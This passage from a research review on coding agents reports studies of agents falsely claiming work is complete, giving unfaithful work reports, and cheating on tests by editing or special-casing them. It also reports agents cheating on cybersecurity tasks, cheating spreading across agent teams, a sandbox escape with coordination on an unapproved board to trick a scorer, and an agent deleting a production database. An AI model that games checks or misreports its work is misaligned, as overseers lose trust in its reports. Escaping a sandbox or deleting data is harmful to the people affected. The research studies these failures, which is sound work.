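Opus 4.8 lost only 3.5 points between the easiest level and the hardest, while Grok 4.5's score fell from 35.9 to 15.5. Opus did well with about 23 screenshots per task and 49 requests to the game, whereas Grok took 74 screenshots and DeepSeek-Flash sent 288 requests, many of them resets and drags. How often an agent looks at the game is therefore a poor measure of how much it learns. All six models took far fewer screenshots of their own copy than of the original. Opus took an average of 5.5 to check its copy and 17.8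 to explore the original.

Qiao and colleagues sorted the copies by the first requirement that each one failed to meet. They class Opus's copy as faithful in 88% of the tasks, but a copy needs only 60 out of 100 for appearance and an average of 50 for the two rule scores to qualify, so a "faithful" game may lack many of the original's rules. When the strong systems failed, they mostly produced recognisable games with wrong rules. DeepSeek-Flash's copies were unrecognisable in 102 of the 125 tasks. Very few copies got the rules right but the appearance wrong.

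The researchers had a language model compare each failed run with a successful run on the same task to find where it went wrong. Most failed runs went wrong before the agent had written any code for the copy. The most common fault was writing scripts to decode a screenshot pixel by pixel instead of viewing it, which made the agent lose track of the layout and the gameplay. This accounted for 36 of the 60 DeepSeek-Flash failures examined and 23 of Grok's 52. The mobile instructions in *VISTA* warn against the same shortcut. Other agents misread the rules or stopped exploring too early, and Kimi K3 wrote no code for the copy in 13 of 58 cases.

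Failures could also begin during self-checking. Grok often looked at a faulty copy and judged it a success. The one Opus failure in this analysis also came from wrongly judging its work a success. An agent may therefore inspect its work as instructed and still wrongly report success.

Claude Code may have favoured Opus, since Anthropic develops both. Qiao and colleagues also tested Opus in four other harnesses, where its overall score ranged from 68.3 in Codex to 58.2 in the open-source OpenHands. They conclude that the choice of model mattered more than the harness. That is true of the combinations they tested, but they did not run GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.5's score of 43.0 may therefore understate what it can do.

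### False reports of completion

Even an agent that runs its check will give a false report if it mistakes a failure for a pass. Several studies from 2026 looked for reports that contradict the agent's own record.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a payments service before its release. The agent had to review every file and state what its review had covered. All the files fitted within the models' size limits. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

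Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. It left the gap unmentioned in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. The first two groups were misleading and made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually failed to mention the gap.

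In a separate experiment, agents covered all the files more often when they were required to delegate work to sub-agents. Of the reviews that still missed some files, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted faults in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of them, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%. Admitting this did not improve the review, but it let the user know that someone still had to check the files.

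These rates come from deliberately demanding jobs. The researchers made the file collections larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward a convincing report as much as finished work, but they did not test this.

Reports from ordinary work have problems too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports sampled from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The accuracy figures from their detection tests imply that about 484 of 2,356 individual claims, roughly a fifth, were false or unsupported.

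Such claims often accompany real work. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was still unfulfilled. In another, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

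In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The set includes only problems that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtle ones. Resolving a case took a median of three more user messages.

Customer-service agents are a useful comparison because their claims can be checked against a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs by eight models. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 47% of failed runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they did so in 3% of failed runs. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, though the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

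These percentages sound more alike than they are, because each is a share of something different:

| Study | What counted | Published share | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VISTA* | Success reported after a failed check | 8.3% of runs | 8.3% |
| Advani | Success claimed in a failed run | 36% of failed runs | 6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Gap in the review denied or left out | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 55% |
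| Yang, He and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of reports | 37.2% |

The last column is the most relevant to how often a user should distrust a report, but its definitions differ. In the coding sessions, a long report with one wrong number counts, while *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* counted only agents that claimed to have finished when their work had failed, and confirmed 13 such cases. One of these agents had admitted that its own tests failed, but it still counted because its message began by saying that both functions were done.

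A judge that reads the record may still miss a false report. Advani gave the customer-service trajectories to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score is the chance that it finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task description, while a simple program that counted words scored 0.83. The judges apparently gave too much weight to confident closing messages.

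The judges in that study were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang, He and colleagues used the much newer GPT-6 Astra. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when asked to find them, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when it checked each claim against the record using a guide to the usual kinds of false claim. The same team wrote the guide and labelled the claims, which may have helped the detector agree with the labels. Still, asking about one claim at a time appears to work much better than asking for a general verdict.

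### What the records leave open

A trajectory depends on both the model and the harness, and both keep changing. According to the *VISTA Leaderboard*, Sonnet 4.6's score rose with each version of Claude Code tested in the first half of 2026, while three GPT models scored lower after Codex moved from version 0.128 to 0.134. Each score covers only ten applications, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The 71.1% of Codex runs that never opened a screenshot could reflect how OpenAI's models behave, how Codex lets them view images, or both. Running the same models in several harnesses would help separate these explanations.

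Records also show only what information reached the agent, not how the agent interpreted it. An agent can open a screenshot and overlook a missing button, as Grok did when it approved its own faulty games.

A skipped step does not necessarily explain a bad result. In an invented example, half of all runs come from strong systems, which open the screenshots 80% of the time and score 0.5 whether they look or not. The other half come from weak systems, which open them 20% of the time and score 0.2 either way. Runs that opened a screenshot would then average 0.44, and the rest 0.26. Looking would seem to add 0.18 points, although it has no effect on any system's score. Looking can also seem to lower scores if agents look more often when they are in trouble.

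*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as an open question which patterns in a record predict success, and how early. Prediction would help stop a bad run early, even without knowing the cause. To measure how much looking at screenshots helps an agent, researchers would have to keep the model and harness fixed and put the screenshots directly into the prompt in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

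## Asking or guessing when instructions are incomplete

Most requests for software leave something out. For example, a person who wants a list of orders "sorted by date" may not say whether the newest should come first. An agent can ask the user about the missing detail, or it can guess and carry on. In experiments, agents often guess when they should ask, but in Anthropic's data on its own product, the agent asks fairly often. These findings are easier to reconcile once we know when a question is worth asking.

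### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and that answering a question takes the user 5 minutes. If redoing the work would take 60 minutes, guessing loses 12 minutes on average (0.2 × 60), so the agent should ask. If redoing the work would take only 10 minutes, guessing loses 2 minutes on average, which is less than the time the user would spend answering.

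Asking saves time on average when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the time needed to redo the work and *c* is the time the interruption takes. The break-even chance is *c*/*L*. For a five-minute interruption, this is about 8% when the rework takes an hour and 50% when it takes ten minutes.

This assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If it only lowers the chance of error from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the condition becomes (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *c*. A vague question, or one the user can't answer, leaves *p*₁ close to *p*₀ and wastes the interruption. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a similar rule to every question an agent might ask. The agent picks the question with the highest value net of its cost, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

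Guessing makes more sense when attempts are fast and easy to reverse, because *L* is then small. If an agent can reorder the list in a minute, the user can look at the result and reply "newest first, please". *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well it would do with and without an answer to a clarifying question, allowing for the chance that the user will correct a bad result. When simulated users could easily correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often estimated that asking first would gain nothing.

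In a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Neither task in these experiments involved coding. In the same experiments, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning.

The agent's speed is only part of *L*, though. The user also has to notice the mistake and explain it, and by then the agent may have built ten other features on it. Some actions can't be undone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups. When a mistake could cause that much damage, asking is justified even if the chance of error is tiny.

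Ji and colleagues tested whether agents become more careful when an instruction is unclear or a mistake would be serious. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how clearly each instruction specified the action and its target. Some versions placed the job on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread. They ran five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and let the agents act without approval for each action. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely reduced their willingness to act.

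The burden of an interruption also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on office work and computer use, which found that an interruption's effect depends on its timing and that people need time to recover from a bad one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person supervising several tasks at once, where a question about one task takes attention that the others may need. An agent can keep *c* down by grouping its questions and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers.

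### A wrong guess that every check accepts

The calculation assumes that someone will discover a wrong guess. The agent's own checks usually won't reveal it, because they are based on the same guess as its code. For example, an agent that decides to put the oldest order first will also expect to see it at the top of the screenshot. The user may not find the mistake until somebody has relied on the list, which makes *L* larger than the agent had reason to expect.

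An agent can sometimes lower *p* without taking up the user's time by looking for evidence outside its own guess. For example, it can check whether every other list in the application shows the newest item first.

By running code, an agent can also discover that the instructions leave a choice open, though not which option the user wants. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes programs based on different possible answers to a question and compares how they behave. The agent needs to ask the question only if the programs behave differently. In tests with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system did better than other methods of choosing questions. It also raised more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model.

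### Telling incomplete requests from complete ones

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (*Ambig-SWE*, 2025, later revised) tested how well agents recognise that information is missing. They took the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which human checkers had judged sufficiently clear, and had GPT-4o shorten each problem report, removing much of the detail. Six models worked on the problems in the OpenHands harness: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o also played the user, answering from the full report and saying it didn't have the information if the report did not contain it.

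When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the models almost never asked any, even if the report was severely incomplete. The researchers then randomly gave each agent either a full or a shortened report, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, while the strongest prompt described questions as critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

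| Model | Neutral prompt: incomplete reports | Neutral prompt: complete reports | Strongest prompt: incomplete reports | Strongest prompt: complete reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

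A perfect agent would ask about every incomplete report and none of the complete ones. Only the two Sonnet models came reasonably close, and each did best with a different prompt. Sonnet 3.5 did better with a moderate prompt, asking about 91% of the incomplete reports and 24% of the complete ones. When the prompt encouraged questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, which is no better than guessing which reports were incomplete. DeepSeek asked less when the prompt stressed that asking was important.

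Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when they were optional, but when another prompt required them, it asked about six per problem, more than any other model. It was evidently able to ask questions but failed to decide that it should.

Every model solved more of the incompletely described problems when it had to ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over working without asking. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with full reports, but Llama reached only 54% of its own, partly because its questions were too general to bring out useful details. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, then searched for the file even after being told.

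The simulated user was probably more helpful than most real ones, since it knew which files needed changing and always replied. GPT-4o also removed more code and error messages than people usually leave out of vague reports. The models are now old, and the best of them already did much better than its predecessor under the neutral prompt. *CONTRA*, which used much newer models, still describes failing to ask necessary questions as a common fault when the agent decides whether to ask.

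### Asking for the right facts

An agent that decides to ask must still choose a useful question. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with 2,250 incomplete tasks made from 750 short programming problems. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote one version without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. A fixed script supplied the user's answers. The prompt told the agents to seek clarification, so the test measured how well they asked rather than whether they would have asked unprompted.

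GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, in an average of 1.5 turns each. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% in 1.9 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, because it often asked about one detail and found the next gap only after getting an answer. With GPT-5, the Codex harness recovered 75% and the Aider harness 40%, which suggests that a harness can greatly affect how an agent handles a conversation. The other agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's O3 and O4, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen3-Coder and CodeLlama-70B.

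Li, Wu and Chang also tested the older model GPT-4o, which solved 89% of the problems when it had the missing information but only 9% when it had to guess and write code straight away. These percentages seem to refer to the 164 problems of HumanEval, which supplied some of the tasks. Reviewers had selected tasks that nobody could solve without making assumptions, so the gap is much larger than one would expect for everyday requests.

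GPT-4o did worst on vague terms, solving 6.7% of problems, compared with 9.8% when goals were missing and 10.4% when conditions were missing. That is a difference of only about five or six problems out of 164, but a plausible reason for it is that a missing condition leaves an obvious gap, while an instruction to "clean up" some data reads like a complete request.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts matter most in larger projects. They shortened SWE-bench reports so that each lacked one to three kinds of information. An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open model, attempted 700 of them without asking questions and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when the reports were complete. To estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the information present and calculated Shapley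 values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, came first with 34% of the total. Details of how to implement the repair (18%) came next, followed by the software version and environment (16%), the steps for reproducing the fault (14%), the expected behaviour (11%) and outside references (7%). An error message often names the file where the program failed, which would explain its value to an agent searching a large project. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

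Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the facts people most often leave out are not the most useful ones, but their published figures are inconsistent. They report in one place that error information was missing from 65% of unclear issues and expected behaviour from 33%, and in another they swap the percentages. If the first version is correct, error information was both the most often missing and the most valuable, which contradicts their argument.

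They then used the ranking to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters whose only job is to ask questions before the coding agent starts. Its reward was the average of four scores. A set of questions scored well if the report didn't already answer them, if they were specific to the problem, if the user could answer them, and if they asked for the more valuable kinds of fact. The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 problems, with GPT-5 playing the user and the same Seed model writing the code:

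| Who asked questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three problems, so the two were about equally good. Its clearer advantage was that it needed 41% fewer questions, and those questions closed three quarters of the performance gap between incomplete and complete reports. CLARITI used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In one case, when a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 asked about software versions, settings and the intermediate files.

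Without the reward for answerable questions, the system solved only 24.4% of problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's prompt with useless text. They may be right, but something else about the training probably contributed to the drop. This version asked answerable questions about as often as GPT-5 nano did (34% of the time), yet the agent solved 29.6% of problems with GPT-5 nano's questions.

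### Building software for a simulated client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that build new software for a client. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, any number of questions, but then has to build the software without further contact. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every acceptance test. In a separate run, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, so that the researchers can tell misunderstandings from programming errors.

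GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 67%. Claude Opus 5 solved 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 60%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, Qwen-3.8 Max 55%, GLM-5.3 54%, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna 49% each, and GLM-5.3 Flash 39%. Missing one requirement is enough to fail a task, so Astra's average for individual requirements was much higher, at 88.5%.

The researchers also varied what two of the models could find out:

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
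|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions cut Luna's chance of failure from 94% to 51%, so *p*₀ − *p*₁ in the earlier notation is 0.43. Even if the conversation took an hour of the client's time, it would save time on average whenever a failed delivery wasted more than about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Luna's work cost about 10 cents per task, so almost all of *L* is the client's loss from receiving the wrong program.

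Even after asking questions, Luna scored 26 points lower than it did with full requirements. The agents decided when to stop asking, and they stopped too soon. On average, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by then, depending on the model, though agents could work out some of the others from the project files. After the client had fully explained a requirement, 3% to 6% of the agents' later answers about it were still wrong, and others were incomplete.

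Surprisingly, agents did much worse when they could also ask questions during coding. Luna succeeded at thirty tasks only when it asked all its questions before coding, and at seven others only when it could keep asking. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that late answers left the agents confused about which of their earlier assumptions still held. An agent that can always ask later may also ask less at the start, when the answers would be most useful.

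*SWE-Clar* does not show whether agents would ask unprompted, because their instructions required them to clarify the important details. The client, played by a model, was also unusually reliable because a supervising model checked every reply before the agent received it. The supervising model sent back drafts for 561 of 4,418 questions. About half of those drafts were wrong, even though the model playing the client had the complete requirements. Real clients make mistakes too, and usually nobody checks their replies.

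### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic's written findings do not give the rates of questions and interruptions on the most complex tasks, but a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), reports them second-hand as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns. A turn is the work done from a user's message until the agent stops.

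Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. These are the five most common on each side:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
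| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops clearly match the experiments, where the request itself is incomplete. Asking the user to choose between approaches can also settle what they want, but the choice may be purely technical. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. In some of those cases, Claude had presumably guessed when it could have asked.

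More experienced users gave Claude more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The differences between the groups may also arise partly because people who dislike working this way are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

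The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of this work did not come close to an unattended run. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic measured its own product and used its own model to classify the sessions. Privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand, and outsiders can't check the numbers. Anthropic also has an interest in the finding, because it trains Claude to ask questions and presents this as a safety feature. It does warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the rate. The study does not measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't.

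### Who succeeds with an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, including what to build and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject. Occupation mattered much less: in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else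 29%.

The difference was larger when something went wrong. Novices achieved verified success in 4% of troubled sessions and experts in 15%. Novices also gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

These results fit the calculation well. A user who knows the subject leaves fewer gaps, which lowers *p*, and notices a wrong guess sooner, which lowers *L*. The agent can then safely do more between messages, and expert users got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with 5 for novices. But Anthropic didn't test this explanation directly. It compared sessions of similar type, value, subject and date, which rules out some alternatives, though experts may differ from novices in other ways.

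The measures of expertise and success also overlap. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well might therefore make its user look more expert. Verified success required a concrete sign, such as a saved change, passing tests or the user's confirmation. But the agent may have written the tests itself, with the weaknesses described earlier, and Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

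### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to disagree

An agent can ask often and still miss many of the questions that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in five is incomplete. If Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as it did with the neutral prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, it would ask questions on 56% of the incomplete requests and 8% of the complete ones. That is 17.6% of all requests, close to the rate Cosmic gives for Claude Code on complex goals. Yet it would ask nothing on 44% of the incomplete requests, and more than a third of its questions would concern complete ones. Anthropic's figures and the experimental results could therefore both be right.

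The units also differ, since the experiments count tasks and Anthropic counts turns. A typical session in the June study had about four turns. If an agent had a 16% chance of asking a question in each turn, independent of the other turns, about half of four-turn sessions would contain at least one question.

*CLEAT* (2026) compared ways to train agents to ask questions and found the same distinction between asking often and asking well. Agents trained with some of the methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether a question was necessary. Asking more often on complex tasks, as in Anthropic's data, suggests some awareness of uncertainty. But a task's complexity doesn't determine whether the request is clear, and even a request to sort a list by date can be ambiguous.

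Instructions and product settings explain much of the remaining difference in how often agents ask questions. The models in *Ambig-SWE* almost never asked unless the prompt invited questions. Anthropic, by contrast, trains Claude to ask and builds Claude Code for people who are present to answer. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes the product's plan mode as most like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, Claude Code can take many steps without asking permission, although it can still ask for clarification.

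Users can also forbid questions, as Willison did for the raccoon game and *VISTA* did for its agents. An agent that obeys may have noticed the gap and asked nothing only because it was told not to, so its silence is weak evidence about its judgement. *VISTA* also told agents to settle open choices silently, which hides the guesses from whoever receives the work. If an agent that could not ask listed its guesses in its final report, the user could at least find a wrong one in a minute or two.

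## Tests for cheating on checks

Suppose a shop asks an agent for code that adds sales tax to orders, and supplies a test with three sample orders. The agent reports that every test passes, yet some customers later pay the wrong amount. The code may be an honest attempt that fails only on discounted orders, which the test doesn't include. The agent may have tested an old copy of the code and mistaken the result for a pass by the current version. Or it may have failed to get one order right and added a line that returns the expected total for that order alone.

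Only the added line is cheating on a check, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. The final report could read the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Adding a discounted order to the test would expose the honest mistake, and running the test on the right copy would expose the mix-up. An agent that cheats could add another special line for every new order it can see, so the shop would have to hide some test orders from it.

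A model's written reasoning can help distinguish cheating from a misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the cheating cases, the reasoning contained an explicit justification, which suggests that models often treat a shortcut as a legitimate solution. But agents sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. A misunderstanding is unlikely in those cases.

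### Why a score invites shortcuts

An unattended agent that can't pass a test honestly has few options. Nobody will answer a question, the stated goal is a pass, and every honest attempt brings another failure. Suppose that each attempt passes honestly with probability *h* and by cheating with probability *k*. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of its passes that are cheats is

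*k* / (*h* + *k*).

With *k* = 0.01, this is about 2% on a task where *h* = 0.5, and 17% on one where *h* = 0.05. If the task has no honest solution, every pass is a cheat, and an agent with ten attempts passes by cheating about 10% of the time. A slight tendency to cheat can therefore go unnoticed on easy tasks but cause real trouble on hard ones.

Training can strengthen the tendency to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If every pass earns the same reward, the formula also gives the share of rewarded attempts that are cheats, which is largest on the hardest tasks. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

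### Tasks with no honest solution

Researchers may find it hard to tell a cheat from an honest pass on an ordinary task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making *h* zero. They took programming tasks that came with a written description and tests, then had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the description. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, so if a function should return 4, the test might require 5. In the other, the tests require both 4 and 5. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

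The tasks were 103 short but hard problems and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the known correct repair could still pass. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, learning after each attempt which tests had failed.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models on the ordinary tasks, cheated on 76% of the repairs with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one wrong answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

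These models date from 2025 or earlier and their successors may behave differently, so the rates are now history. The effects of changing the conditions are more useful. All the figures below are for contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% → 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5 | Repairs | 66% → 54% |
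| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | Repairs | 33% → 38% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | Repairs | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3 | Repairs | 49% → 12% |

The strict prompt already told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, but the harness kept the run going for a fixed number of turns and reported every failure, so an agent that obeyed had no way to end the run. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agent a phrase it could use to end the run and call for a person, GPT-5's cheating fell by five sixths. This is good evidence that being unable to call for a person contributes to cheating, at least in OpenAI's models. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

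Opus 4.1 cheated less when it could read the tests but not change them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for the models tested, but they then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

The cheating rate is an imperfect measure of honesty because it counts only cheats that work. An agent that tries to cheat and fails scores as well as an honest one. This may partly explain why stronger models tended to have higher rates, and why models cheated more on repairs that had been easy before the tests changed.

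An agent may also pass an altered test because it misunderstood the task. In one case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and explained that old settings should keep working. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading of the task.

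That explanation convinced Claude Opus 4, which they had asked to look for cheating in the records. Overall, Opus 4 detected cheating in 57% to 65% of the repairs where an agent had cheated. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

Long runs are harder to check. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test based on 169 records of research agents at work. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and the researchers made the other 128 by inserting cheating commands into normal runs. The records contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. Eight models had to find the cheating commands, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored only 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms.

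### What newer models do

Newer models still cheat in some tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published the same month, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Prompts that forbade cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to as little as 8.5%. Even so, eight models passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and a warning made four models cheat more. The tasks may have encouraged shortcuts, because an agent passes by submitting a hidden answer, no matter how it found it.

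In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating in teams of agents, using six models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that the team would accept work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Some of them may have taken the instruction literally, since it nearly makes passing the tests the whole goal.

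Cheating then spread among the agents. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Catching one agent's shortcut may therefore do little to protect a shared project if the other agents can still see the shortcut.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a serious case of this outside a controlled experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to trick the test's automatic scorer.

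Researchers can also study cheating on tasks that have an honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than impossible tasks are, and detection doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the program can recognise only the planted shortcuts.

### Gray Swan's comparison

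In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

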